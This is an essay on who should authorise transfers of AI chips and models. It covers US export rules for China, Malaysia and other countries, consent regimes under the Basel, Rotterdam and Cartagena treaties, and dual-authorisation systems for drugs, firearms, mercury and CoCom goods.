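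Several of these conditions protect American customers from shortages but don't restrict how a Chinese buyer might use the chips. The 50 per cent cap limits the quantity China can receive, but that limit rises with sales in the United States. In 2022 BIS had worried about small numbers of chips reaching the Chinese military. It would now consider sales of up to half the American volume, although only for chips below the new performance limits.

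The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change partly on commercial grounds. In a BIS press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS also presented US leadership in AI as a national security benefit, so it treated the commercial and security aims as connected. But the fee gives the US government a direct financial interest in approving sales, which makes it harder to tell how much the security assessment affects its decisions.

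The testing requirement may also help to collect the money. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds at the same time. A chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the tariff could apply when it enters.

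BIS expected the new policy to produce about 100 more licence applications a year. The policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so Chinese companies that wanted to own chips in other countries still faced a presumption of denial. The Chinese company in the example would have had a better chance of a US licence to buy its own 1,000 H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, though it could still rent the Malaysian company's chips without a licence.

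### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this kind of renting in an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to a BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

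The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries. It called this requirement a logical extension of its existing controls, since these companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves. It reviews applications case by case and exempts *commercial recommender systems*, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

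Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable. Companies may have relied on BIS's earlier position on renting.

The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects significantly more scrutiny of sales to data centres run by third parties.

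The Malaysian order therefore needs a licence even if all the customers are local. If the Chinese company rents all 1,000 chips, the order also falls under the control on data centres, because 15.8 million TPP is above the 12 million limit. BIS decides in both cases and does not need the Malaysian government's consent.

The Malaysian company may need another licence after delivery. If it obtains a licence for local customers and signs a contract with the Chinese company two years later, it would have to apply to BIS itself, even though the chips have not moved and it is not American.

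An American cloud company could bring the same 1,000 chips to Malaysia without the new destination licence, as long as the exporter met certain reporting requirements. BIS may expect American companies to be easier to supervise, but the exclusion also gives them an advantage over Malaysian competitors. The exclusion does not apply to the control on data centres, so the American company would still need a licence to rent all the chips to the Chinese company.

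Where chips don't need a destination licence, a data centre can serve Chinese customers without a licence up to the limit of 12 million TPP. In Portugal, for instance, a company could rent out 757 H200s to a Chinese customer, because they come to just under that limit. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share work and data over a network as if they were one facility, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by spreading chips across several buildings. Morrison Foerster says companies may want to comment on the threshold and on how computing power is added up.

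BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make chips for other companies. When an unapproved designer orders an advanced chip, the factory must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless adequate evidence shows otherwise. BIS gave designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome this presumption. It wanted more oversight of companies that might design their own chips and have them made in a third country.

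Finally, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country allocations and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for companies that need advanced chips in order to develop, produce or store them. As a result of the repeal, buyers in countries such as Poland and Portugal generally no longer need a licence. The Malaysian company's 1,000 chips would have needed only a notice to BIS under the AI Diffusion Rule, but now need a licence. A much larger order, however, would no longer be subject to a fixed national ceiling.

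BIS argued in 2025 that a single leak of an advanced model could do lasting harm, but the control on model weights has since ended, and the new rule contains no general licence requirement to replace it. Chip restrictions can make such a model harder to train, but they do not stop its developer from sending a finished copy abroad.

### What recipient governments can do

At no stage has a sale of chips to the Malaysian company needed Malaysia's agreement.

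| Period | Local customers | Chinese company rents all 1,000 chips | Malaysian government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | No licence | No licence | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | Notice to BIS | Notice to BIS | Could offer assurances to raise the national allocation |
| May 2025 to November 2026, in practice | No licence | No licence | None |
| Since 19 November 2026 | BIS licence for the destination | BIS licence for the destination and the end use | Can comment and negotiate |

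The assurances in the AI Diffusion Rule came closest to giving recipient governments a formal role. A company that wanted more chips than its country's allocation allowed had to give BIS the names of officials in its government who could discuss security commitments. The list of qualifying countries in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) was still empty in July 2025.

BIS has set most of its security conditions for companies rather than governments. A data centre operator might have to guard its buildings, screen its customers or disclose who owns them. These measures can be useful to the host country, but BIS chose them to protect US interests. Malaysia might worry more about a data centre's use of electricity and water, which the licensing rules do not require BIS to consider.

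Governments can also bargain with Washington outside the licensing procedure, as several Gulf states have done. Their influence depends on what they can offer, such as investment or cheap energy, and a small country with little to offer may gain nothing. Anyone can submit public comments, but BIS does not have to follow them.

A recipient government can still refuse chips under its own laws, as China did with the H200, but it cannot make BIS approve a sale. US rules also do not require BIS to ask whether the recipient government objects before granting a licence.

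The November 2026 rule adds pressure on recipient governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system, and may blacklist the people and companies involved. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to supervise its data centres for Washington, although the United States did not need its consent to the rule.

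According to the US regulations in the eCFR, the United States seeks cooperation from like-minded countries, but "at this time these controls are maintained only by the United States". BIS can therefore change the rules without persuading anyone else, as it has done repeatedly since 2022, but it has to rely on companies and officials abroad who had no part in writing them.

The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise it afterwards. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported on 17 November that Singapore was reviewing the new controls.

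## The case for letting the recipient state decide

Malaysia had no vote on the American rules that determine which chips it may receive. For pesticides, hazardous waste and genetically modified seeds, many governments have agreed by treaty to leave the decision on imports largely to the importing country, where most of the harm would occur. If farm workers in Kenya will breathe in an insecticide from a German factory, a Kenyan authority can weigh their health against the crops the insecticide would save. A country with different pests, or with protective clothing for its workers, may reasonably decide differently about the same product.

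Sellers know more than buyers about a product, which counts in favour of supplier licensing, but they also earn more if buyers think the product is safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts a dissent on nuclear tests by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. He thought that unequal knowledge was instead a reason to make whoever creates a threat of irreversible damage prove that the activity is safe, since they may hold most of the information about it.

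A government that refuses a product still has to keep it out. One with few laboratories and customs inspectors may not notice a shipment arriving, especially if it is falsely labelled. The exporting state can inspect the factory and stop the shipment before it leaves. Supporters of prior informed consent (PIC) therefore want the exporting state to provide information before the decision and help enforce it afterwards.

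Mehri's *Prior Informed Consent* (1988) compared PIC with two alternatives. Under a notice system, the exporting government describes the hazard, but the goods can leave unless somebody objects. Under an export ban, companies may not sell abroad what their own government forbids at home. Mehri conceded that bans protect people better than PIC does, but thought them paternalistic because the exporting country would decide what everyone else may use. PIC gives up some of that safety to respect the importing country's sovereignty.

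### From banned pesticides to binding treaties

In the 1970s and 1980s, companies could often export products that their own governments considered too dangerous to sell at home. In April 1977 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's nightwear treated with TRIS, a flame retardant that scientists had linked to cancer. According to Mehri, companies kept exporting the garments for more than a year, sending about 2.4 million to Asia, Africa and South America. In 1981 exporters shipped over 270,000 tonnes of pesticides to developing countries, including about 14,000 tonnes of products whose approval US regulators had suspended or cancelled.

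The United States did tell importing governments about such pesticides, but the notices went to their embassies in Washington and often reached the local authorities after the pesticides had arrived.

Waste caused more public anger. Between 1986 and 1988 the ship Khian Sea carried incinerator ash from Philadelphia around the world, as India Environment Portal's *Against waste* recounts. The crew tried to unload it in several countries, and the ship changed its name twice. In 1988 Italian businessmen dumped more than 2,000 drums, sacks and containers of hazardous waste at Koko, a small port in Nigeria, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The Nigerian Tribune's *BCCC-Africa's move to improve Nigeria's national reporting on movement of hazardous waste* reports that the shipper had passed the waste off as fertiliser.

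Nigerians learned of this from Nigerian students in Pisa, not from the Italian government. Ladapo (2013), in *The Contribution of Cartoonists to Environmental Debates in Nigeria*, describes how the students sent translated Italian press reports to news agencies at home. Nigeria then made Italy take the waste back. When two ships set out with the drums, residents of Italian port cities refused to receive them, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Olsen and Princen, in *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South*, call the affair a catalyst for the negotiations that led to the Basel Convention, which governments adopted in March 1989.

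Prior informed consent (PIC) took longer to establish for chemicals. In 1985 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) issued a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides. The seventh draft had included PIC, but negotiators dropped it from the final version even though more than a dozen countries, including Malaysia, Brazil and Kenya, had supported it. David Bull, who ran an environmental centre in Nairobi, accused the United States and the European Community of covertly sabotaging the provision.

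The Netherlands started a voluntary scheme of its own in 1986. Shell used it eight times in the first year for the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin. Being asked prompted one government to decide to stop importing them, because it feared that richer countries would reject its crops over the residues. Shell then stopped selling there.

FAO and UNEP added prior informed consent (PIC) to their voluntary codes in 1989. Their joint paper for the later treaty talks, UNEP/FAO (1995), gives its purpose as helping countries control imports of unwanted chemicals. Under UNEP's *London Guidelines for the Exchange of Information on Chemicals in International Trade* (1989), countries could choose whether to take part as importers, but UNEP expected all exporting countries to respect the importers' decisions. Officials at the 1992 Rio summit called for a binding version. Governments adopted one, the Rotterdam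 Convention, in September 1998, and it came into force in February 2004.

### Rotterdam: one answer for all future imports

Suppose Norway and Brazil ban an insecticide that Kenya still imports. Under the treaty text published by the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat (2015), Norway and Brazil each have 90 days after their ban takes effect to notify the secretariat. The secretariat checks the two notifications and, because they come from different regions, passes them to a committee of government-appointed experts. If the committee recommends listing the insecticide, it drafts a *decision guidance document* that describes the chemical and the reasons for the bans. The parties to the treaty then decide by consensus, so a single exporting country can block a listing, much as Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar lists.

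A developing country can also start the process alone if a highly toxic pesticide is making its people ill. It does not need to have banned the pesticide first.

Kenya has nine months to file an *import response* after the secretariat sends out the guidance document. It can refuse the insecticide, accept it with or without stated conditions, or give an interim answer, which may include a request for help evaluating the chemical. In its guide to the procedure, FAO advises governments to ask whether their workers use the chemical in the same way as workers in the countries that banned it, and whether safer alternatives would work locally. After considering these questions, Kenya may well decide to keep importing the insecticide.

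If Kenya refuses, the exporting states must make their companies comply within six months of the secretariat's first report of the decision. The reports come only twice a year, so if Kenya takes its full nine months to file a refusal and just misses a report, the refusal could take 21 months from the start of that period to bind foreign exporters. Kenya can forbid imports under its own law in the meantime.

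The treaty gives importers less power over chemicals the parties have not listed. If Norway bans a chemical and a Norwegian company exports it to Kenya, Norway must notify Kenya before the first shipment and again before the first shipment of each later year, but it does not need Kenya's consent.

### The trade-neutral rule

Under the *trade-neutral* rule, a party that refuses a listed chemical must refuse it from every source and end domestic production for domestic use. Kenya, for example, may not refuse the insecticide from Germany while buying it from India or making it for its own farmers. If a party accepts the chemical on conditions, the same conditions must apply to every supplier, foreign or domestic.

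The rule makes it harder to use health as an excuse for protecting a local manufacturer or punishing a foreign government. It also reassures exporting states that if they enforce Kenya's refusal, Kenya will not buy the chemical from their competitors. But Kenya could still manufacture the insecticide for sale abroad while forbidding it at home.

The reassurance is weaker when a competitor's country is outside the treaty. Kenya must still refuse the competitor's product, but the competitor's government has no duty to help it do so. FAO warns that companies in such countries may keep exporting despite a refusal. The United States, a major exporter of chemicals, has not joined the Rotterdam, Basel or Cartagena treaties.

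UNEP included a milder version of the rule in its 1989 guidelines, advising governments not to control an imported chemical more strictly than the same chemical made domestically or bought from another foreign supplier. The Basel Convention has no equivalent, so a country can refuse all foreign waste while continuing to bury its own.

### Basel: written consent before the waste moves

Suppose a company in Rwanda wants to send used lead-acid batteries through Uganda to a recycling plant in Kenya. Under the treaty text in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025), Rwanda must notify the Ugandan and Kenyan governments in writing or make the company do so. The notice must state clearly how the shipment could affect health and the environment.

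Kenya answers in writing and can consent, set conditions, refuse or ask for more information. Rwanda must not let the batteries leave until it has written confirmation of Kenya's consent and of a contract requiring the plant to manage them in an "environmentally sound" way. Kenya can agree to let one notice cover regular shipments of the same waste to the same plant for up to twelve months.

Uganda can also veto the shipment, because the batteries could leak on its roads. It has 60 days to respond, and Rwanda normally needs its written consent. The consent procedures in the other two treaties do not cover goods in transit.

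Everyone who takes charge of the batteries signs a document that travels with them. The recycling plant must tell the exporter and the Rwandan authorities when the batteries arrive and when it has finished processing them. If the exporter and the authorities hear nothing, they must alert Kenya.

If the contract cannot be completed after the batteries have left, and nobody can arrange another safe way to deal with them, Rwanda must ensure that the exporter takes them back, normally within 90 days. The deadline is 30 days if the exporter made the shipment illegal, for example by sending it without consent or obtaining consent by fraud. If the exporter will not act, Rwanda may have to bring the batteries back itself. In a case like Koko, the exporting state would have a treaty duty to deal with the falsely described waste, even if residents of its ports objected.

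Under Basel, Rwanda must also block the shipment if it has reason to believe that the plant will handle the batteries unsafely, even if Kenya has agreed, so the recipient does not have full control.

### Cartagena: consent to a new organism

The Cartagena Protocol, which governments adopted in Montreal in January 2000, covers *living modified organisms*, meaning living things with new combinations of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology. Its version of prior informed consent (PIC), called *advance informed agreement*, applies before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment, even if no country has banned that organism.

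Suppose an Indian company wants to send Kenya a new insect-resistant cotton for planting. Under the *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000), India must notify Kenya or require the company to do so, and Indian law must require the company's information to be accurate. Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. It can then follow the treaty's procedure or its own law, provided that law is consistent with the treaty.

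Under the treaty's procedure, Kenya must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment, but it can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it. The company can ask Kenya to keep commercial information confidential, but not the summary of the risk assessment.

Kenya has 270 days from receiving the notice to approve the cotton, with or without conditions, or to prohibit it. It can extend the deadline, and time spent waiting for more information does not count toward it. It has to give reasons unless it approves the cotton without conditions. It may refuse even if scientists are unsure how much harm the cotton could do, and it can change its decision later if new evidence appears.

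Grain for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade in genetically modified crops, follows a looser procedure. A government that approves such a crop at home must tell the other parties within 15 days through a shared database, and each can then decide under its own law whether to import it. The full consent procedure applies to seed for planting but not to a cargo of maize for a mill, even though some of that maize could grow if planted.

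### What happens when nobody answers

Small authorities often miss deadlines, so the treatment of silence affects how much protection a right of consent gives them.

| Procedure | If the importing state does not answer | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Exporting states must block the chemical for one year | They need not block it if the country has registered it, or has used or imported it before without banning it |
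| Basel | The waste may not leave | None for the importing state; a transit state can choose to treat 60 days of silence as permission |
| Cartagena, for release into the environment | Silence does not count as consent | The importing state can say in writing that a shipment may proceed after at least 90 days without its consent |
| Cartagena, for food, feed or processing | Silence counts as neither consent nor refusal | The state may specify otherwise |

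Under the Rotterdam Convention, existing trade can mostly continue if the importing country doesn't respond. This would apply to Kenya, which already imports the insecticide in the example. A country that has never used the chemical gets more protection, because exporting countries must block exports to it for a year, starting six months after the secretariat reports the missing response.

The Basel rule is the safest for an overworked authority. Its drafters could be stricter because few people suffer if waste stays where it is, whereas farmers may lose a crop while waiting for a pesticide.

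In 1986 the European Commission proposed a consent system for chemicals in which exporters could proceed if the importing government did not respond within 60 days. Mehri thought this differed only slightly from a notice system, because the importing government still had to object to stop the goods. The criticism applies less to the Cartagena Protocol, where that arrangement applies only if the importing state chooses it.

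### Why consent is more than an import ban

An ordinary Kenyan import ban binds people in Kenya. A German company that ships a banned insecticide there may lose its cargo at Mombasa, but it has not necessarily broken German law. Once Kenya's refusal to import the insecticide takes effect under the Rotterdam Convention, Germany must also prevent such shipments.

FAO suggests that exporting states could make it an offence to export listed chemicals without a permit, and issue permits only for exports to countries that have consented. This looks much like the export licensing of sonar or chips, with inspectors, paperwork and penalties in the supplier state, but the licensing officer carries out the recipient government's decision.

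Recipient consent has some of the same weaknesses as export licensing. If a state refuses a chemical as a pesticide, exporting states don't have to block it for industrial use, and a customs officer cannot tell from a bulk shipment what the buyer will do with it. FAO suggests asking the importer to declare the intended use, which is similar to the promises that export licensing depends on.

The three treaties bind supplier states to different degrees. Basel goes furthest, since the exporting state must wait for written consent and may have to take the waste back. Rotterdam requires exporting states to enforce refusals and, on request, to help importers obtain information and manage chemicals safely. Cartagena requires notice and accurate information, but it does not as explicitly require the exporting state to block every shipment that the importer refuses. Its parties must adopt measures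 against illegal shipments, and the affected country can ask the country of origin to dispose of such shipments.

### When a poor country cannot afford to refuse

Critics of prior informed consent can point out that a right to refuse is worth little to a government that badly needs money. In 1980 newspapers reported that a Colorado company had offered the president of Sierra Leone $25 million for the right to send waste there. Officials may take bribes, and a large employer may threaten to leave. Mehri conceded that corruption and corporate pressure could "make a mockery" of consent.

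Supporters can reply that removing the right would leave the country weaker still. Without it, the company could make the same offer and ship the waste without waiting for an answer. Under PIC, the company needs a written decision from a designated authority, and under Rotterdam and Cartagena other governments can see that decision. Ministers then find it harder to deny that they agreed, and opponents at home have a decision to challenge. Basel also makes a shipment illegal if someone obtained consent by fraud, though it does not mention economic pressure.

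This reply shows that consent is better than having no say, but not that consent is enough, and governments have since added protections that do not depend on it. A Basel amendment in force since December 2019 prohibits hazardous waste exports from members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), EU countries and Liechtenstein to other countries, if the exporting state is bound by the amendment. African states went further in the Bamako Convention, which prohibits imports of hazardous waste into Africa. UNEP quotes a declaration under that treaty that calls such imports "a crime against humanity". Under a joint prohibition, no government has to turn down payment for accepting waste on its own.

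These bans also take a choice away from the recipient. A Ghanaian plant that could process German waste safely cannot buy it, even if Ghana's government approves. So where pressure is severe, the defence of recipient consent relies on limits that no single recipient can waive, or on a second check by the supplier state.

A government may also consent because it cannot judge the risk. In the 1980s the weedkiller paraquat killed more than 1,200 people in Malaysia through accidents, suicides and exposure at work. The Malaysian Pesticides Board had approved it for general use. The board's chairman said in 1986 that it lacked the expertise and equipment to study the effects of toxic pesticides. It had not completed any studies in nine years, so a right to refuse would not have changed much without better advice.

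The treaties provide some help, since the Rotterdam secretariat can assist with evaluations and Cartagena lets the importer pass the cost of a risk assessment to the exporter. But an exporter that does the assessment has a reason to understate the danger, so the importing country still needs someone who can check it. The BRS Secretariat's *Shared Responsibility and Cooperation in the Trade of Hazardous Chemicals* lists laws, data systems and trained experts among the things countries need for the Rotterdam procedure to work.

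The American pesticide industry called prior informed consent "inherently impractical, burdensome, and bureaucratic" and warned that farmers could lose crops while waiting for permission. Mehri answered that importers could plan ahead or choose a product that no government had restricted, but admitted that experience with waste shipments, which are seldom urgent, did not settle the matter.

### What the argument would mean for AI

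There appears to be no published proposal to apply PIC to AI. A related paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), treats the Cartagena Protocol as a deal for sharing benefits with the Global South, not as a model of consent. It also describes a US-led partnership that would transfer advanced models to licensed organisations in participating countries. Applying PIC to AI would therefore extend treaty law, and the idea has no established advocate.

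Still, parts of the argument carry over. Suppose an American company offers a medical chatbot to patients in Kenya. If the chatbot recommends the wrong dose, a Kenyan patient suffers. The company may have tested the chatbot mostly in English and assumed that users could check the advice with a doctor, much as pesticide makers assumed that users would have gloves and respirators. The company knows its test results, but Kenya's health ministry may have nobody who can reproduce them.

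Kenya would also need help to enforce a refusal if the chatbot runs on servers abroad. It could order internet providers to block the service, but users could get around this. The US government could order the company to turn away Kenyan customers, which would not stop everyone but would put the duty on the business that runs the service. In this respect, the case for involving the supplier state is stronger for remote access than for pesticides.

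A Rotterdam-style treaty would be a poor fit for the chatbot, because such a treaty would normally cover a product only after countries in two regions had banned it. The treaty could build on some existing bans. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits placing certain AI systems on the market, and a treaty could require the EU to notify other countries when European companies offer them such systems. But most AI products are not illegal anywhere.

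The Cartagena Protocol is a closer model, since it covers new organisms before anyone has banned them. A similar treaty could let Kenya require the company to pay for tests in Swahili, publish a summary and wait for Kenya's answer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* supports part of this, arguing that developers should bear the burden of proof and that AI products should stay off the market until their possible harms are understood. But a regulator in the developer's own country could impose those requirements without asking Kenya.

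Timing would be difficult because leading developers often release a new model less than 270 days after the previous one, and the Cartagena Protocol allows 270 days for a decision. The protocol requires consent only before the first shipment of an organism, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A small authority could not keep up if every update needed consent, but exempting all updates would let a company win approval for a weak model and then replace it with a much more capable one.

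A trade-neutral rule would limit how recipients could use their veto. If Kenya refused the American chatbot as unsafe, it would also have to refuse equivalent Chinese products and stop Kenyan companies from offering their own. That would be reasonable if the concern was bad medical advice. But a government might object to a chatbot because a foreign company would hold its citizens' medical records, or because a foreign state could cut the service off. A rule modelled on Rotterdam would not support a refusal on either ground, because both apply only to foreign suppliers.

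The argument is weaker for chips. Malaysian officials can inspect the building that houses the 1,000 H200s in the earlier example, so Malaysia needs less help from a supplier than it would with a service run from abroad.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the supplier state has no separate shipment to Kenya to stop. The supplier state could ask the developer to block downloads from Kenya, but anyone elsewhere could pass on a copy. To enforce Kenya's refusal reliably, it would have to prevent publication, which would let Kenya decide for every other country that might want the model.

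## The case for requiring both states to agree

Suppose an American company wants to install a powerful AI model on a server in Nairobi for use in Kenyan hospitals. Kenya's health ministry would want to know whether the model gives safe advice in Swahili, while American officials would want to know whether thieves could copy the weights and use them to plan cyberattacks on the United States. Under export licensing, the American officials could approve a model that gives patients bad advice, because their job is to protect American security. Kenya could accept a badly guarded server under prior informed consent (PIC), because most of the damage from a theft might happen elsewhere.

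Dual authorisation would let either government stop a transfer. The argument for it is that one transfer can endanger both the supplier's security and the recipient's people, and that neither government has enough reason or information to protect the other. The supplier state usually knows more about the product, and the recipient state knows more about who will use it and what local regulators can handle.

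The two models are compatible, since a customs officer can ask for both an export licence and an import permit. Governments already combine them for drugs under the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, for guns under the United Nations' *Protocol Against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001) and for mercury under the *Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2013). CoCom, the Western suppliers' group of the Cold War, used a similar procedure for strategic goods. The Basel Convention partly combines them too, since an exporting state must block waste that it expects the recipient to mishandle.

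| Goods | What the recipient's approval should catch | What the supplier's check should catch | Confirmation of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics | Invented buyers and drugs the country does not want | Orders above the country's estimated needs | Always |
| Firearms | Guns the country has not agreed to admit | Missing import licences and objections from transit states | If the supplier state asks |
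| Mercury | Unwanted mercury and, from outside the treaty, mercury from forbidden sources | Uses the treaty does not allow | Not required |
| CoCom goods | Importers who have not promised to keep the goods | Sales likely to reach the Soviet bloc | By a separate certificate |

### Morphine

Suppose a wholesaler in Ghana orders ten kilograms of morphine from a British manufacturer. Under Article 31 of the Single Convention, the wholesaler first obtains an *import certificate* from the Ghanaian authorities, stating that they approve the import. The manufacturer has to show this certificate to the British authorities before they can issue an *export authorisation*, which must cite the certificate's number and date. One copy of the authorisation travels with the morphine, and the British government sends another to the Ghanaian government.

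When the morphine arrives, Ghana returns the authorisation to Britain with a note of the amount imported. If ten kilograms left Britain and Ghana reports eight, both governments know that two are missing. Ghana must also return the authorisation if the permitted period runs out, so a shipment that never arrives should be noticed.

The British authorities also have to check the quantity. Each country estimates how much of each drug it needs for medicine and research, and other countries must not knowingly allow exports to it beyond that total, except for amounts intended for re-export. If a corrupt official in Accra signs a certificate for a tonne of morphine, Britain should still refuse. Ghana can submit a higher estimate, but it has to explain the change.

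If the morphine passes through Senegal, officials there must see a copy of the export authorisation and prevent anyone from diverting the shipment. If someone asks to redirect it to Mali, Senegal must treat the request as a new export from Senegal to Mali. Some lower-risk preparations are exempt from most of these steps.

### Rifles and mercury

Article 10 of the Firearms Protocol follows the same order. If an Italian company wants to send rifles to a dealer in Peru through Panama, Italy must verify that Peru has issued an import licence and that Panama has said in writing that it does not object before Italy issues an export licence.

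If any of the three countries has not authorised the shipment as the protocol requires, the shipment is illicit trafficking, which members must treat as a crime. An Italian licence therefore does not protect a seller who knowingly ships rifles without Peru's agreement.

The protocol does not apply to transactions between states, and it exempts some other state transfers on national security grounds. An AI treaty that copied these exemptions might not cover some of the largest chip deals, which governments negotiate themselves.

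Article 3 of the Minamata Convention forbids a party to allow mercury exports unless the importing state has consented in writing and the mercury is for a use that the treaty permits or for safe temporary storage. The treaty does not prescribe an export licence, but this rule means the exporting state has to check the intended use even when the recipient has consented. A recipient that has not joined the treaty must also certify that it has measures to protect people and the environment.

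A party to the mercury treaty that imports mercury from a country outside it needs a certificate that the mercury does not come from newly opened mines or from old chlorine plants whose surplus the treaty requires owners to dispose of. Parties could opt out of this requirement for a time if they had strict controls of their own. A state receiving an AI model could similarly ask for proof that the model's developer had followed certain safety rules, even if the developer's own government had not signed up to them.

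### Import certificates under CoCom

CoCom's members adopted their certificates early in 1951, according to the CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), a confidential US government study. A French company that wanted to buy an American machine tool promised the French government not to re-export the tool without its approval. The French government issued an import certificate, and the American seller attached it to the application for an export licence. After the tool arrived, the French government issued a *delivery verification*, which confirmed that the tool had come under French export controls.

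On paper this is close to the procedure for morphine, but French officials did not have to decide whether the tool was good for France. According to the National Academies Press' *Glossary*, the importing government certified that the importer had made the required promise. Both governments' signatures served to keep the tool away from the Soviet bloc, which suited France because it had joined the embargo. A recipient that did not share the supplier's aim would have gained little from the certificate except access to the goods.

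The second signature did help with enforcement. Traders had been forging certificates, and the CFEP Drafting Group thought members had largely stopped this, mainly by sending copies directly between governments. But the group also cited an estimate that about 80,000 tons of embargoed copper had reached the Soviet bloc in one year in the early 1950s. It counted Chile and Mexico, which exported strategic goods but did not belong to CoCom, among the problem countries. Chile used the certificates for only some of its copper.

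The procedure remained in use after CoCom ended. US arms export rules, which FindLaw (2025) lists as current in January 2025, still allow the licensing office to require it for some sales to private buyers. It also applies to American importers, who, according to BIS, may need a US import certificate before a foreign government will license a sale to them. The US government therefore already issues the kind of document that dual authorisation would require from a recipient, and a version for chips would not need much new administration.

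### Certifying whole countries

Officials can attach a certificate to a crate of chips, but they would struggle to certify AI that arrives over a network or inside another product. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of shipments. Under this plan, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them.

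Member states would then refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. Suppose a country lets its companies train dangerous models without supervision and fails the assessment. Its carmakers could not sell cars with domestic driving software to member states, and its data centres could not buy advanced chips from them. Passing would end the import ban and remove one obstacle to buying chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for exports, so the supplier could still refuse the chips on other grounds.

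Much of this is borrowed from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. ICAO does not ground planes, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if its oversight falls short. A government that wants its airlines to fly to New York therefore has a strong reason to meet the standards.

The IAIO could require each country to license the developers of powerful models and the owners of large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest example thresholds of 10²⁴ training operations for a model and 1,000 data-centre chips for a facility. The training threshold now looks low, since 1,000 H200s running at their peak 16-bit speed would reach it in about twelve days, but the proposal allows it to be adjusted over time.

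Members could discourage cheating by making compliance with the trade rules a condition of certification. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certificate. Governments often leave it to others to punish violators, but here they would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if a key country left.

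The IAIO could monitor AI companies for small countries that cannot afford their own inspectors, and its board would include states without leading AI industries. This would partly address the worry that a right of consent is of little use to a regulator without a laboratory.

But the plan joins import and export controls without giving the recipient a decision on each transfer. If both the United States and Kenya were certified, an American medical chatbot could enter Kenya without anyone asking the health ministry. Kenya could still set stricter rules under its own law, as some countries do in aviation. A certificate would show that American regulators met the international minimum, which might be more useful to Kenya than a veto it lacked the staff to use well. But it would not show whether the chatbot worked in Swahili. Certification is better suited to dangers that every country shares,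 such as help with biological weapons, than to local ones.

The import rule would also be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell which models were used to design a car or write its software, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, with governments agreeing on the structure within six months. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023 and other countries have held more since, but governments have not created the organisation they proposed. The US government also sorted countries in its AI Diffusion Rule, but it did so alone. Trager and colleagues had suggested that a small group of states could begin without the rest. The United States has since formed such groups, but not around common safety standards.

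### American agreements with recipient governments

The United States has required a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia since October 2023. In May 2025 the White House announced an AI partnership with the UAE, including plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. It also promised to finance or build data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

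In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, so the Saudi government almost certainly wanted the chips.

Both sides agreed to these deals, but that alone does not give them shared control. The sales must stop if Washington withdraws a licence, whereas the terms that the White House announced do not oblige American officials to enforce Abu Dhabi's refusal of a shipment. The terms also include no provision for telling Emirati residents of any hazard. The UAE accepted the supplier's conditions in return for a great deal of computing power. That may be a good bargain for the UAE, but Washington still makes the licensing decision.

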